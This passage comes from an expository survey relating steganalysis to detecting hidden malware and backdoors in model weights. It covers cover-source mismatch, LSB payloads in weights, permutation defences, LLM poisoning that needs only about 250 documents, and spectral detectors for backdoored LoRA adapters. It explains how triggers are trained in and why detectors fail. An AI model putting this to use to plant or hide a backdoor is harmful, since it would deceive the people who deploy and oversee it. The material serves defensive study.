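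Looking at more covers is not enough to learn their distribution. A greyscale block of eight by eight pixels can take 256⁶⁴ values, or about 10¹⁵⁴. A trillion photographs of a million pixels each contain about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ such blocks, so nearly all possible blocks would never appear, and the sample would provide no direct evidence of how probable they are. Any usable model therefore needs assumptions, for instance that distant pixels are independent. More photographs can refute such an assumption but can't prove it. Böhme cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that this is true of all scientific theories.

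Alice can therefore preserve only the regularities she knows about. OutGuess, for example, makes extra changes to an image to restore statistics that its embedding has disturbed. Böhme reports that no method of this kind had withstood detectors designed to find traces of the restoration, and that some were less secure than simpler methods. Such methods fall short because the values in a cover depend on each other in ways that nobody fully knows and that Alice can't work out from a single cover.

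Making fewer changes doesn't always make a message harder to detect. Böhme imagines a stereo recording in which Alice hides a message by shifting the phase of some frequencies. Shifting k of them at random in each channel creates differences between the channels that natural recordings don't have. Shifting 2k of them identically in both channels makes twice as many changes but is harder to detect.

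Instead of using natural covers, Alice could generate her own, such as fractal images, whose distribution she would know exactly. But she would then need a plausible reason to send fractals, and few people have one. Böhme concludes that security guarantees are impossible whenever the sender does not fully control the source of the covers.

Similarly, the warden can measure his false alarm rate on the covers he has collected, but that rate may not hold for a camera that comes out next year. In 2010, Ker proved a result parallel to the square root law for a detector with imperfect information about the source, but nobody can calculate ε for real photographs.

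A warden can show experimentally that ε is large, and therefore that an embedding method is insecure. If a detector has 10% false alarms and 10% misses on some source, the bound above implies a relative entropy of at least 0.8 × log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits, for that source. No number of failed detectors can show that the method is secure, because another detector may use a regularity that they ignored.

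### What the warden is supposed to know

Results in steganalysis depend heavily on how much the warden knows, which researchers do not always state. In *Kerckhoffs in Prison*, Beneš and Böhme (2024) separate five things he might know: the embedding method and the key that Alice and Bob agree on, the cover source Alice picks (such as a camera), the cover she draws from it (such as a photograph), and the message she embeds. For each of these, the warden may be certain of the choice, know nothing about it, or have some idea of which options are likely.

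Cryptographers usually follow Kerckhoffs' principle, from 1883, by which a system should stay secure even if everything except the key is public. Steganography can't follow it literally. If the cover were public, the warden could compare it with the file Alice sends, and with overwritten last bits he would miss the message only if every payload bit happened to match the bit already there. For a message of 20 bits, the chance of that is about one in a million. Beneš and Böhme therefore distinguish several wardens, none of whom has the key:

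| Warden | Cover source | Embedding method | Message | Cover itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Realistic" | one or more of these three unknown | (same) | (same) | unknown |
| With a cover-source oracle | can draw covers from it | may be unknown | may be unknown | unknown |
| With white-box embedding | may be unknown | can run it on covers of his own | may be unknown | unknown |
| Kerckhoffs-in-prison | known | known | known | unknown |
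| Kerckhoffs | known | known | known | known |

Cachin's warden belongs in the fourth row because Cachin assumes that all parties know the probability distributions. Lyu and Farid's one-class detector had no access to an embedding method, but it had something close to a cover-source oracle because its training and test photographs came from the same collection. A defender who poisons adapters with triggers they choose has white-box embedding, but may know little about how the uploader of the suspect adapter trains benign ones.

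Knowledge of the cover can also be partial. A JPEG file may contain a small preview made before the embedding, which gives the warden a blurred version of the original. Calibration gets similar partial knowledge from the stego object itself. Beneš and Böhme's scheme does not measure how much each piece of knowledge improves accuracy, and it treats the choice of cover, method and message as independent, which they admit may not hold in practice. But it does show why blind detection is difficult in the field, where a warden who has no examples from Alice's camera and software has to use somebody else's cover distribution.

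### When covers come from another source

The square root law makes large images dangerous for Alice only if the warden knows the source. In the earlier example with a million values and a payload of 10,000, the sum of the values has a standard deviation of 1,000 across covers. Embedding moves the sum by ten standard deviations, so the AUC is practically 1.

Now suppose that the covers come from many cameras, and that the mean value differs between cameras with a standard deviation of 0.01, a hundredth of the variation within an image. All the values in an image share this offset, so it does not average out. It moves the sum by about 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, as much as the message does, and the AUC falls to 0.76. A larger image does not help if the payload grows with it, because the offset's effect on the sum grows at the same rate. The warden has to learn about the source to estimate the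 offset.

*Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis* (Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne, 2024) reviews 102 papers on this problem and defines a cover source by every step of taking and processing the image, the order of the steps and their settings. Differences between sources are typically much larger than the shift that embedding causes. In one example, three programs converted the same kind of raw file, containing only random noise, into a picture with only the basic steps. The correlation between two JPEG coefficients in one program's output was nearly the opposite of that in another's. The programs had created regularities that a detector could easily wrongly treat as properties of photographs.

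Researchers had noticed the problem by about 2006. It became hard to ignore in 2010, when the organisers of BOSS, a public steganalysis contest, added test images from a source missing from the training set, and all the contestants' detectors did much worse on them. The organisers of the two later ALASKA contests deliberately mixed cameras, settings and processing. Neural networks did well there with few false alarms, which could suggest that they had overcome the mismatch.

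Giboulot, Bas and colleagues (2022), in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*, tested that conclusion. For each source they took 10,000 small greyscale JPEG covers and made a stego object from each with J-UNIWARD, at a payload of 0.3 bits per coefficient. They trained a modern network on 70% of one source's images and tested it on every other source. Their error rate is the average of false alarms and misses at the best threshold, so guessing gives 50%. They also trained a network on a mixture with equal numbers of images from each source, keeping the total at 10,000 covers. Some of the results:

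| What differs | Trained on | Tested on | Error | Error if trained on the test source | Error if trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and ISO | Nikon D610 | Canon 500D | 44.3% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Camera and ISO | Canon 500D | Nikon D610 | 14.6% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| ISO only | Leica M9, ISO 160 | Leica M9, ISO 640 | 27.6% | 18.7% | 23.7% |
| Colour interpolation only | Canon 500D, bilinear | Canon 500D, PPG | 49.5% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
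| Colour interpolation only | Canon 500D, PPG | Canon 500D, bilinear | 30.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

ISO is a camera's sensitivity setting, and higher values give noisier images. In the first two rows, the effect of ISO can't be separated from the effect of the camera, because the Canon images were taken at ISO 1600 and the Nikon images at ISO 100. The Leica row shows the effect of ISO alone, because the photographer took the same scenes at both settings.

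The last two rows are the most informative. A camera sensor records one colour at each pixel, and software fills in the other two, using a method such as bilinear interpolation or PPG, which are both simple. The camera, the ISO and the scenes were the same in both rows, yet a detector that was almost perfect on bilinear images was no better than guessing on PPG images. It had learned what a hidden message looks like in photographs processed with bilinear interpolation.

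Giboulot and colleagues put the largest increase in error from processing at 49 percentage points. All increases of 49 points or more came from networks trained on very heavily sharpened images, and on those cameras such networks had failed to learn even the source they were trained on. Without them, the largest increase was still 48.5 points. The camera made a bigger difference. On the Nikon, which had the least noisy images, the same changes in processing usually raised error by less than 9 points, although they raised it by up to 21 points for a detector trained on bilinear images.

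The subject of the photograph had a smaller effect than its processing. With the camera and processing fixed, training on smooth images such as blue skies and testing on highly textured ones raised the error by about 12 points. Changing the processing of textured images raised it by as much as 32 points.

Across the literature, Mallet and colleagues found that JPEG compression had the largest effect, and that later processing steps generally mattered more than earlier ones. Differences in the quality setting, compressing twice, and even using another program's version of the JPEG standard can all cause mismatch. Their ranking is rough because, to compare studies, they divided each increase in error by the error without mismatch, which exaggerates the effect on sources that are easy to begin with. The increase from 0.1% to 30.1% in the table counts as 300-fold, while the one from 1.5% to 49.5%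 counts as 32-fold. They suspect that this inflated their figure for colour processing.

### Remedies and their limits

A warden who knows Alice's source can train his detector on it, which removes the mismatch between his training images and hers. He rarely knows it, and researchers who study mismatch often quote the remark that he would need the suspect's help to get it. All other approaches have to work without access to her source.

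Mixed training worked well in Giboulot and colleagues' experiments, as the last column of the table shows. The network was trained on far fewer images from each source than a specialised detector would be, but usually lost only a few points. This was an improvement on older detectors. *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis* (Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues, 2020) had compared mixed and specialised training using the hand-designed features of the time, and mixed training needed far more images.

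But every source in those tests was also in the mixture. The good results show, as the ALASKA contests had, that one network can learn several sources at once, but not that it can handle a source it has never seen. Mallet and colleagues report that accuracy falls much further on unseen sources. The choice of training sources therefore matters more than their number. *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis* treats this choice as a covering problem, in which a few sources should between them be close to all the others. Mallet and colleagues draw on that 2022 paper, among other work, to conclude that a small, careful selection is better than a huge collection gathered blindly.

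The alternative is to train one detector per source, identify the source of each suspect image, and use the matching detector. Wu and colleagues used the same idea when they searched for reference images with similar sensor noise. If the identification is right, this works as well as knowing the source. The obstacle is the number of sources, since five cameras, four ISO settings, seven ways of processing and a hundred JPEG quality settings already make 14,000 combinations. Mistakes in identifying the source add to the detector's own errors, and an image from a source outside the collection has no matching detector.

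This explains an apparent contradiction in Mallet and colleagues' review. Separate detectors beat a single detector trained on the mixture when the list of sources is fixed, but mixed training does better in their pooled results from many studies. When the list is open-ended, the single detector at least doesn't depend on recognising the source.

A less demanding remedy is to shift the features from each source to a common centre. Suppose a feature averages 4 among covers from one camera and 9 among covers from another, and embedding raises it by 1. A threshold of 4.5, learned on the first camera, flags nearly everything from the second. If the warden subtracts each camera's cover average, covers from both cameras lie around 0 and stego objects around 1, so a threshold of 0.5 works for both.

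But to find the second camera's average, he needs a batch of its images, and he doesn't know which are covers. If Alice has hidden a message in every one, the batch averages 10, and subtracting 10 removes exactly the shift he is looking for. Recentring also leaves correlations unchanged, so it would not help with three programs that make the same two coefficients correlate differently. More elaborate methods also align the shapes of the two distributions. *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis* (2023) starts from the difficulty of identifying which distribution the suspect images belong to, and uses a geometric distance between sources to decide which training data are close enough.

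Such distances still predict errors poorly. Many are symmetric, so they give the same number whichever camera is used for training, but the error depends on the direction. In the table, training on the Nikon and testing on the Canon raises the error by 27.5 points, while the reverse raises it by 13.

When none of this works, the detector should at least not give a verdict. Chaumont suggests that the ultimate solution may be to detect the mismatch and raise an alarm or withhold the decision. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) offers a way to detect the mismatch in a set of images from one suspicious source. It uses one classifier to distinguish covers from stego objects and another to distinguish images with one embedded message from images with two. The steganalyst runs the first classifier on each suspect image, embeds a further message in the image, and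 runs the second classifier on the result. The second should find one message if the first classified the image as a cover, and two if the first classified it as stego. Frequent disagreement means that the classifiers don't fit the source and that their verdicts deserve little trust.

The check is not blind, because it needs an embedding method to add the further message. Agreement between the classifiers also doesn't prove that both are right, since the same unfamiliar processing can mislead them in the same direction. A warden who abstains must still decide whether to let the image pass, which allows Alice to evade him by using an unusual source, or stop it, which blocks images from everyone with an unusual camera. New sources also keep appearing. *Are Deepfakes a Game Changer in Digital Images Steganography Leveraging the Cover-Source-Mismatch?* examines AI-generated images as covers because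 they might give the sender the advantage of an unusual source.

Images have a usable cover distribution once the source is known. With one camera and fixed processing, a detector can have an error rate below 1%, and the square root law holds approximately. Photographs in general have no comparable distribution, and defining the source more cleverly would not produce one, because a narrow definition leaves few examples to learn from and a broad one lets in variation larger than the traces of a message. Steganalysts get their best results when someone has already decided which images to compare a suspect image with.

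## Hidden files and hidden behaviour in model weights

Steganalysis is already used, in its literal sense, to find files hidden in model weights. The weights take the place of a photograph's pixels, and the payload is usually malware unrelated to the model's behaviour. This case falls between a photograph and a backdoored adapter, and it shows which parts of the analogy between steganalysis and backdoor detection hold when the cover is a set of weights.

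### The low bits of a weight

Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign s, eight give an exponent E, and the other 23 give a fraction f, which runs from 0 to just under 1. The value is

(−1)^s · 2^(E − 127) · (1 + f)

With s = 0, E = 123 and f = 0.5, the weight is 2⁻⁴ × 1.5 = 0.09375. Changing the last fraction bit changes the weight by less than 0.00000001. Replacing the last 16 bits changes it by less than 0.0005, or about half a percent of its value. Replacing all 23 could change it to anything from 0.0625 to almost 0.125.

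The low bits look nearly random because nothing in training favours particular values for them. A single training step of 0.00001 changes a weight more than a thousand times as much as flipping its last bit would, so that bit ends up as 0 or 1 more or less by chance. The highest fraction bits are more regular because small weights are more common than large ones. A weight between 0.0625 and 0.125, for example, is more likely to be in the lower half of that range, so its first fraction bit is more often 0 than 1.

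The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so weights lack even the slight correlation that a pixel's last bit has with its neighbours. An encrypted payload in the lowest bits can therefore look just like the bits it replaced. A model hub that accepts 32-bit weights comes close to letting users exchange random bits, which Cachin thought no warden would let prisoners do.

The number format of the weights affects how easy a hidden file is to detect, much as the camera does for photographs. Many language models use a 16-bit format with seven fraction bits. If someone converts such a model to 32 bits, the last 16 bits of every weight are zero, so a file hidden there would be obvious.

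### Finding files in weights

Weights can hold large files. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023) describes an early demonstration in which researchers hid a 36.9-megabyte malware sample in a network and lost about 1% of its accuracy. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same spare capacity to compress models, since engineers can store a model in fewer bits if the low bits of its weights hardly matter.

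Gilkarov and Dubin (2023), in *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, tested several ways of detecting such files. They overwrote the lowest 1 to 23 bits of every weight with malware in four collections of small image classifiers, one collection per data set. They then trained detectors to tell clean networks from altered ones. The table shows how well their best detector did on the collection trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. It also shows how much the overwriting damaged those networks and DenseNet121, a much larger classifier, as measured later in *Model X-Ray* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2024).

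| Low bits overwritten | Accuracy of the small networks | Accuracy of DenseNet121 | Accuracy of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45% | 74% | |
| 8 | 45% | 74% | 13% |
| 16 | 45% | 74% | 24% |
| 20 | 45% | 71% | 100% |
| 21 | 43% | 55% | 100% |
| 22 | 39% | 9% | 100% |
| 23 | 30% | 0% | 100% |

On all four collections, the detector was at least 99% accurate at 19 bits or more and less than 50% accurate at 16 bits. An attacker who uses 16 bits can fill half the file without reducing the model's accuracy, so the detector failed in the range that an attacker would choose.

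Accuracies far below 50% are odd when half the networks are clean. A likely explanation is that every altered network had a clean twin. Gilkarov and Dubin trained on 80% of the networks, so the twin of a test network was usually in the training data with the opposite label. If the payload changes almost nothing, a classifier that matches a test network to its twin will give it the twin's label, which is wrong. It would mislabel the 80% of test networks whose twins were in the training data and get half of the rest right, for an accuracy of 10%. One of their classifiers scored between 10% and 13% on all four collections when the payload was small. If this explanation is right, clean networks differed from each other far more than from their own altered copies.

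Gilkarov and Dubin also tried a detector trained only on clean networks. It used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, and flagged any set of weights that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. With all 23 bits overwritten, it caught at least 96% of the altered networks, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about half of the clean ones in three collections and more than 80% in the fourth. The researchers had hoped to build a single detector that worked on all architectures. That failed, so they trained a separate one for each, much as steganalysts train one detector per camera.

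Their later detector in *Model X-Ray* needed only six training models, where the earlier method had used about 40,000. It splits each weight into its four bytes, draws the bytes as greyscale images, and uses a small network to map clean and altered models to different regions of a feature space. A new model gets the label of the nearer group. On architectures it had not seen, the best version was 100% accurate once the payload took up six or more low bits of every weight. On networks of 10 to 100 million weights, it was at least 70% accurate at six bits and 100% accurate at 16.

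These results may overstate how well the detector works. The payloads were malware samples, repeated until they filled every weight, and program code has regularities that encryption would remove by making the bits look random. Some versions of the detector also detected MaleficNet, which spreads each payload bit thinly over many weights, but Gilkarov and Dubin picked those versions from many training runs and tested them on only three clean networks.

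Hidden payloads are even harder to detect in language models. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so a one-megabyte payload would be 0.007% of the file. *MEASER* (2025) reports that the 2023 approach missed the payloads it was tested on in open language models, and that calculating its features over billions of weights took too much computation to be practical.

### A reference made by fine-tuning

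*Calibration-based Steganalysis for Neural Network Steganography* (2023) adapts calibration from JPEG images to network weights. The steganalyst fine-tunes the suspect network a little further to get a reference network, just as JPEG calibration crops and recompresses a suspect image to get a reference image. The method computes statistical moments of the weights in both networks, such as the mean and variance, and combines them as input to a logistic regression that classifies whether the suspect network contains a hidden file. The paper reports better detection than earlier methods when the payload is small compared with the network.

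The method works only if fine-tuning disturbs the traces of embedding and leaves the rest of the network much the same. This is plausible for a hidden file, since each training step changes low bits at random. But a backdoor is part of what the network has learned, which ordinary fine-tuning tends to preserve. Kurita, Michel and Neubig designed backdoors to survive fine-tuning by someone else. A reference made by fine-tuning a backdoored adapter would probably contain the backdoor too, so subtracting the reference would remove the difference the defender is looking for.

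### Matching the roles

The comparison between a hidden message and a backdoor assigns four roles:

| Steganography | Backdoored adapter | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Trigger | The model has to recognise the trigger |
| Message | Behaviour | Nothing like encryption makes all behaviours look alike |
| Embedding method | Training on poisoned data | The changes cannot be counted or located |
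| Cover | Benign adapter | It usually never existed |

The attacker keeps the trigger secret, like a key, and a detector has to work without it. But the defender has a little more to find than a steganalyst does. The weights of a backdoored model must contain something that responds to the trigger, while a key need not leave anything in the file. Unlike a wrong key, which yields nothing, a wrong trigger may also work if it is close enough, as Lelle's RFC citations did.

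Encryption turns any message into random-looking bits, so a steganalyst can ignore the message's content. An attacker has no equally simple way to make all behaviours look the same in the weights. Teaching a model to print one word and teaching it to write insecure code are different changes, and a detector that works on the first may miss the second. Behaviours also have no agreed measure of size comparable to a message's length in bits, which makes any law about payloads hard to apply to them.

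An embedding method makes changes to a finished cover that can be counted. If an attacker overwrites X low bits of each weight, a weight has a 1 in 2^X chance of staying the same. Gilkarov and Dubin found that the share of unchanged weights roughly halved with each extra bit, as expected. Nobody can make such a count for poisoned training, because each weight depends on the whole training set. The attacker also chooses the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the mix of examples, so "poisoned training" covers many methods.

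### A file can be inert, a backdoor cannot

The clearest evidence that a hidden file doesn't affect a model's behaviour is that defenders can destroy the file without changing the model's outputs. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the next layer multiplies their outputs by 2 and 5 and adds the results. If the defender swaps the two neurons and swaps the 2 and the 5 to match, the sum is the same for every input. But the weights are now in a different order, so a program that extracts the hidden file by reading them in sequence gets nonsense.

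Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry*, tested ways to destroy files that MaleficNet had hidden in five image classifiers. Shuffling destroyed the file in every case without reducing accuracy. Further training for up to 50 passes over the data destroyed it in only one of the five. Deleting weights worked only when it removed enough to lower accuracy by a fifth or more. They chose removal because they thought no detection method was reliable, and they note that the distribution of network weights is harder to characterise than that of more conventional covers.

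Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, extended the defence to every weight of a language model. In their tests on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, it destroyed the payloads of all the earlier hiding methods they tried, wherever in the model the payload was. In practice, rounding errors make the shuffled model slightly different from the original. The two models gave the same most likely next token at about 99% of positions at 16-bit precision, and at practically all positions at 32-bit precision.

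A shuffle that preserves the model's output on every input cannot remove a backdoor, because it also preserves the output on inputs that contain the trigger. A defender also cannot count on scrambling the low bits of the weights, since a change that leaves the model's behaviour intact will usually leave the backdoor intact.

Having to work does impose a minimum size on a backdoor. Suppose the trigger produces an input x of length 10 at some layer, and the backdoor has to shift that layer's output by a vector v of length 2. The smallest update that does this is

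ΔW = vxᵀ / ‖x‖²

Its Frobenius norm is 2/10 = 0.2. It has no effect on inputs orthogonal to x, which is one way a backdoor can leave behaviour on ordinary prompts unchanged. If the legitimate part of the update has a norm of 3 and is orthogonal to the backdoor, the whole update has a norm of √(3² + 0.2²), or about 3.007. A different random seed could easily change the norm by more than 0.007, so a backdoor of the guaranteed minimum size may be undetectable from the norm of the update. The minimum for each layer is smaller still if the backdoor is spread across several layers.

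A file can be hidden in a model's weights without changing what the model computes. Wood and Stringer analyse a message encoded only in the order of the neurons. As far as they know, training favours no order over any other, so they take the cover distribution to be uniform over all possible orders. Cover distributions for real weights can rarely be written down this way. With a secret key, the message is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense against a warden who lacks the original model, but only because the order of the neurons doesn't affect the model's computation.

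### No earlier version

When an attacker trains an adapter on clean and poisoned examples together, the same entries of its matrices A and B serve both the legitimate task and the backdoor, so an analyst cannot remove the backdoor and examine what remains.

Honest training could also have produced a whole distribution of adapters, any of which could serve as the missing cover. If the attacker had left out 25 poisoned examples and kept everything else the same, including the random seed, the remaining examples would have fallen into different batches, and each training step would have started from slightly different weights. Another seed would have changed the result again. The suspect adapter's deviation therefore depends on which benign adapter the defender compares it with.

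In an experiment, researchers can train many adapters with and without poison and compare the two groups to see whether poisoning changes the weights on average. But the comparison can't show a defender what one particular adapter would have looked like without poisoning.

A cover does exist when an attacker takes a finished benign adapter, trains a backdoor separately, and adds the two updates. The analogy with embedding is then close. If the updates have ranks 8 and 2, their sum generally has rank 10, which might look unusual, but the attacker can compress it back to rank 8. Attackers can also train the backdoor together with the task, and a detector that relies on the two updates having been trained separately would miss those backdoors.

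### A fixed number of poisoned examples

Alice is tempted to hide a bigger message in a bigger cover, but an attacker who wants one particular behaviour has no such reason to use more poison samples on a bigger model, and might not need to. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether bigger models require more poison samples.

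They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

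The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. Its effect was measured by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably broken text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

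Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave similar results. These fine-tuning results are more relevant to adapters. Lelle's result with 25 poisoned examples is similar, though Lelle did not vary the amount of clean data in the same way.

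Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours (gibberish, switching from English to German, complying with harmful requests), and a more complicated one might need more poisoned examples in a larger model. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and they did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. They also counted documents and measured behaviour, but did not measure how far the poison moved the weights. The "fixed size" is therefore the number of poisoned documents, and the change a weight detector would look for may not be fixed.

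### What the base model is worth

A warden who has the original photograph can look for a hidden message by comparing the suspect copy with it. An untouched copy is identical to the original, while a stego object almost always differs, so even one changed pixel is strong evidence of a message. A defender who has the public base model can't detect a poisoned adapter this way, because every adapter, honest or poisoned, changes the base model, so the mere presence of a difference is not evidence of poisoning.

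A better comparison is a warden who has the raw file from Alice's camera and receives a photograph that she has edited. He can compute every difference between the two, but Alice may have sharpened the picture, changed the colours and compressed it, all of which change the file much more than hiding a message does. To tell which differences suggest a message, he needs to know what honest editing does. Giboulot and colleagues' results on colour interpolation show that this is a lot to know.

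A defender who has the base model can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model, leaving only the update. This removes what was learned before fine-tuning, much as a high-pass filter removes most of a photograph's content. The defender then needs to model only the distribution of benign updates, which is a smaller problem than modelling the distribution of all language models.

In some cases the defender can use the base model as the original. If an uploader claims that a file is an exact copy of a well-known model, any difference disproves the claim. Wood and Stringer exclude a warden who has the original model from their analysis because he could detect a reordering by direct comparison. The defender can check a converted copy almost as well by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. If the uploader instead claims that the file is their own fine-tuned version,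 the defender has no such check.

*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) studies adapters that teach a model to hide secrets in its ordinary-looking text. It runs the model and fits probes, small predictors trained to recover the secret from the model's internal activations. It then repeats the fitting on the base model, without the adapter, to measure how much the score varies by chance. The method flags an adapter if its score falls outside the base model's 95% band at every layer tracked. In one group of models, taken from five open language models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, two kinds of probe together flagged every adapter, though each kind missed one on its own.

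The band shows how much the score varies on one unchanged model, but not how far an honest adapter would move it. This may matter less here than it would for the overall size of an update, because the probe measures how easily one can read the secret from the activations, which training an honest adapter is unlikely to increase. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) reports the same signature, with probes recovering secrets from the last layers of malicious models much more accurately than from base models. It also proves that a model can encode large payloads while general measures of its output, such as perplexity, stay within the range of normal fine-tuning. Both results suggest that comparison with the base model works best when the defender knows what kind of behaviour to look for, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor does not know this.

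### The square root law and larger models

The square root law implies that a payload of fixed size becomes harder to detect as the cover grows. In the simple Gaussian case, the relative entropy is m²/2n for a payload of size m in a cover of size n, so it falls as 1/n. If a backdoor is like a payload of fixed size, backdoors should be harder to detect in the weights of larger models.

If poisoning the smallest model in Souly and colleagues' study (600 million parameters) produced a relative entropy of 5 nats, a detector without false alarms would miss at least 0.7% of poisoned models. The 5 nats figure is invented, because nobody has measured the real one. For the largest model (13 billion parameters), n is about 22 times as large, so the relative entropy would fall to 0.23 nats and the detector would miss at least 79%.

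The effect would be weaker for adapters, because n is the number of trained values, not the size of the base model. Doubling the width of a square weight matrix from 4,096 to 8,192 quadruples its number of entries but only doubles the number of values in a rank-8 adapter, from 65,536 to 131,072.

This is an inference by analogy, and several of the law's assumptions fail for backdoors:

- **The payload is fixed.** The poisoning results fix the number of examples. The resulting change in the weights could grow with the model, in which case the evidence need not shrink.
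- **The changes are independent and spread over the cover.** Training can concentrate a backdoor in a few directions of the update, where a detector that measures those directions might still find it.
- **The values in the cover depend on each other only in a limited way.** All 16.8 million entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 update of rank 8 come from the same 65,536 numbers.
- **Covers of different sizes are otherwise alike.** People train larger models with different learning rates, data and settings, which change the weights as well.
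- **The warden knows the cover distribution.** A defender knows it at best roughly, and errors in his idea of it don't average out as the model grows.

The first two of these could make the defender's position better than the law suggests, but the last makes it worse. The inference therefore does not give a formula for how large a backdoor a given adapter can hide. It is a reason not to assume that a detector tested on small models will work on large ones. Lelle's result was weaker on the larger of two models, which is consistent with this, but two sizes are too few to test a law.

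To run the equivalent of Ker and colleagues' photograph test on adapters, researchers would use one family of base models in several sizes, one task, and the same poisoned examples throughout. They would need benign adapters trained from many seeds at each size, because a falling AUC could mean either that the backdoor's trace had shrunk or that benign adapters varied more.

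## Detecting backdoored adapters from their weights

Researchers have built several detectors that look for backdoors in weights without running the model. A simple one, by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, turns each adapter into twenty numbers and combines them into one score.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

Each layer of a language model has an attention mechanism, through which a token draws information from earlier tokens. The mechanism uses four weight matrices, called the query, key, value and output projections. The detector computes five statistics for each of the adapter's updates to these four matrices in one layer.

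It first shrinks each update to a small matrix with the same singular values. At rank 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 update has 16.8 million entries but at most 16 singular values above zero, so it would be wasteful to compute them from the full matrix. Instead, write B as Q₁R₁ and the transpose of A as Q₂R₂. The columns of Q₁ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are those of Q₂. R₁ and R₂ have only 16 rows and 16 columns. Then

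BA = Q₁ (R₁R₂ᵀ) Q₂ᵀ

Multiplying by Q₁ and Q₂ᵀ changes directions without stretching anything, so the 256-entry core R₁R₂ᵀ has the same non-zero singular values as the whole update. In the earlier example, where B was the column (1, 0) and A was the row (3, 4), R₁ is 1, R₂ is 5, and the core is the single number 5.

Four of the five statistics depend only on the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in descending order. Here they are for two invented updates of rank 4, where p is each singular value's share of the total:

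| Statistic | Formula | (10, 1, 1, 1) | (4, 3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading singular value | σ₁ | 10 | 4 |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σσ²) | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Energy concentration | σ₁ / Σσ | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ p ln p | 0.79 | 1.38 |

Both sets of singular values add up to 13. In the first, one direction dominates the update, which gives high concentration and low entropy. The second set is almost even, so its entropy is close to the maximum for four values, ln 4 (about 1.39). If a backdoor is a simple rule that dominates the update, poisoned adapters should look more like the first.

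The fifth statistic, kurtosis, depends on the individual entries of a matrix and is high when a few of them are extreme. The leading singular value and Frobenius norm measure an update's size, so doubling every entry doubles both. The other three statistics measure its shape and stay the same.

Because the statistics have different scales, the detector converts each to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for benign adapters. If concentration averages 0.40 among benign adapters with a standard deviation of 0.10, an adapter at 0.60 has a z-score of 2. Logistic regression then learns from labelled benign and poisoned adapters how much weight each z-score deserves:

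P(poisoned) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here z lists the twenty z-scores, w lists their weights and b is a constant.

The last step is choosing a threshold. If the benign and poisoned adapters' scores do not overlap on the validation data, the threshold is set a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest poisoned one. With scores of 0.40 and 0.80, for example, it would be 0.50. If the scores overlap, the threshold is the one with the largest difference between the share of poisoned adapters caught and the share of benign ones flagged.

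### Perfect scores on three base models

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the detector on adapters for three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model they used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration, and another 50 of each for testing. They trained the benign adapters on eight public data sets, including general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), school mathematics (GSM8K), reading comprehension (SQuADv2) and programming (HumanEval). Half the poisoned adapters had a rare token as the trigger, and half had a particular phrase or pattern. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of their training data. The detector separated the two groups perfectly on all three models.

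The first version of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* reported 97% accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B, the only model it tested. Its detector caught 48 of 50 poisoned adapters and flagged one of 50 benign ones. It added the four updates together before computing the five statistics, so an entry of 5 in one projection could cancel an entry of −5 in another. The later version avoids this by keeping the projections separate. This change plausibly improved the detector, but chance could easily explain the difference between three errors in a hundred and none.

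In the first version, kurtosis (0.45) and energy concentration (0.35) had by far the largest weights, and entropy had the smallest (0.04). Entropy largely repeats what concentration measures, so its low weight doesn't mean it is uninformative. In the later version, no statistic was the strongest on all three base models, so a defender can't pick one in advance and expect it to work on a new model.

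The first version also scores one poisoned adapter as a worked example, but the figures can't all be right. The adapter's leading singular value is 8.5 and its concentration is 0.92, so its singular values must add up to about 9.2. The Frobenius norm can't exceed that sum, but the example gives it as 12.3. The example shows how the score is calculated but isn't reliable as a measurement.

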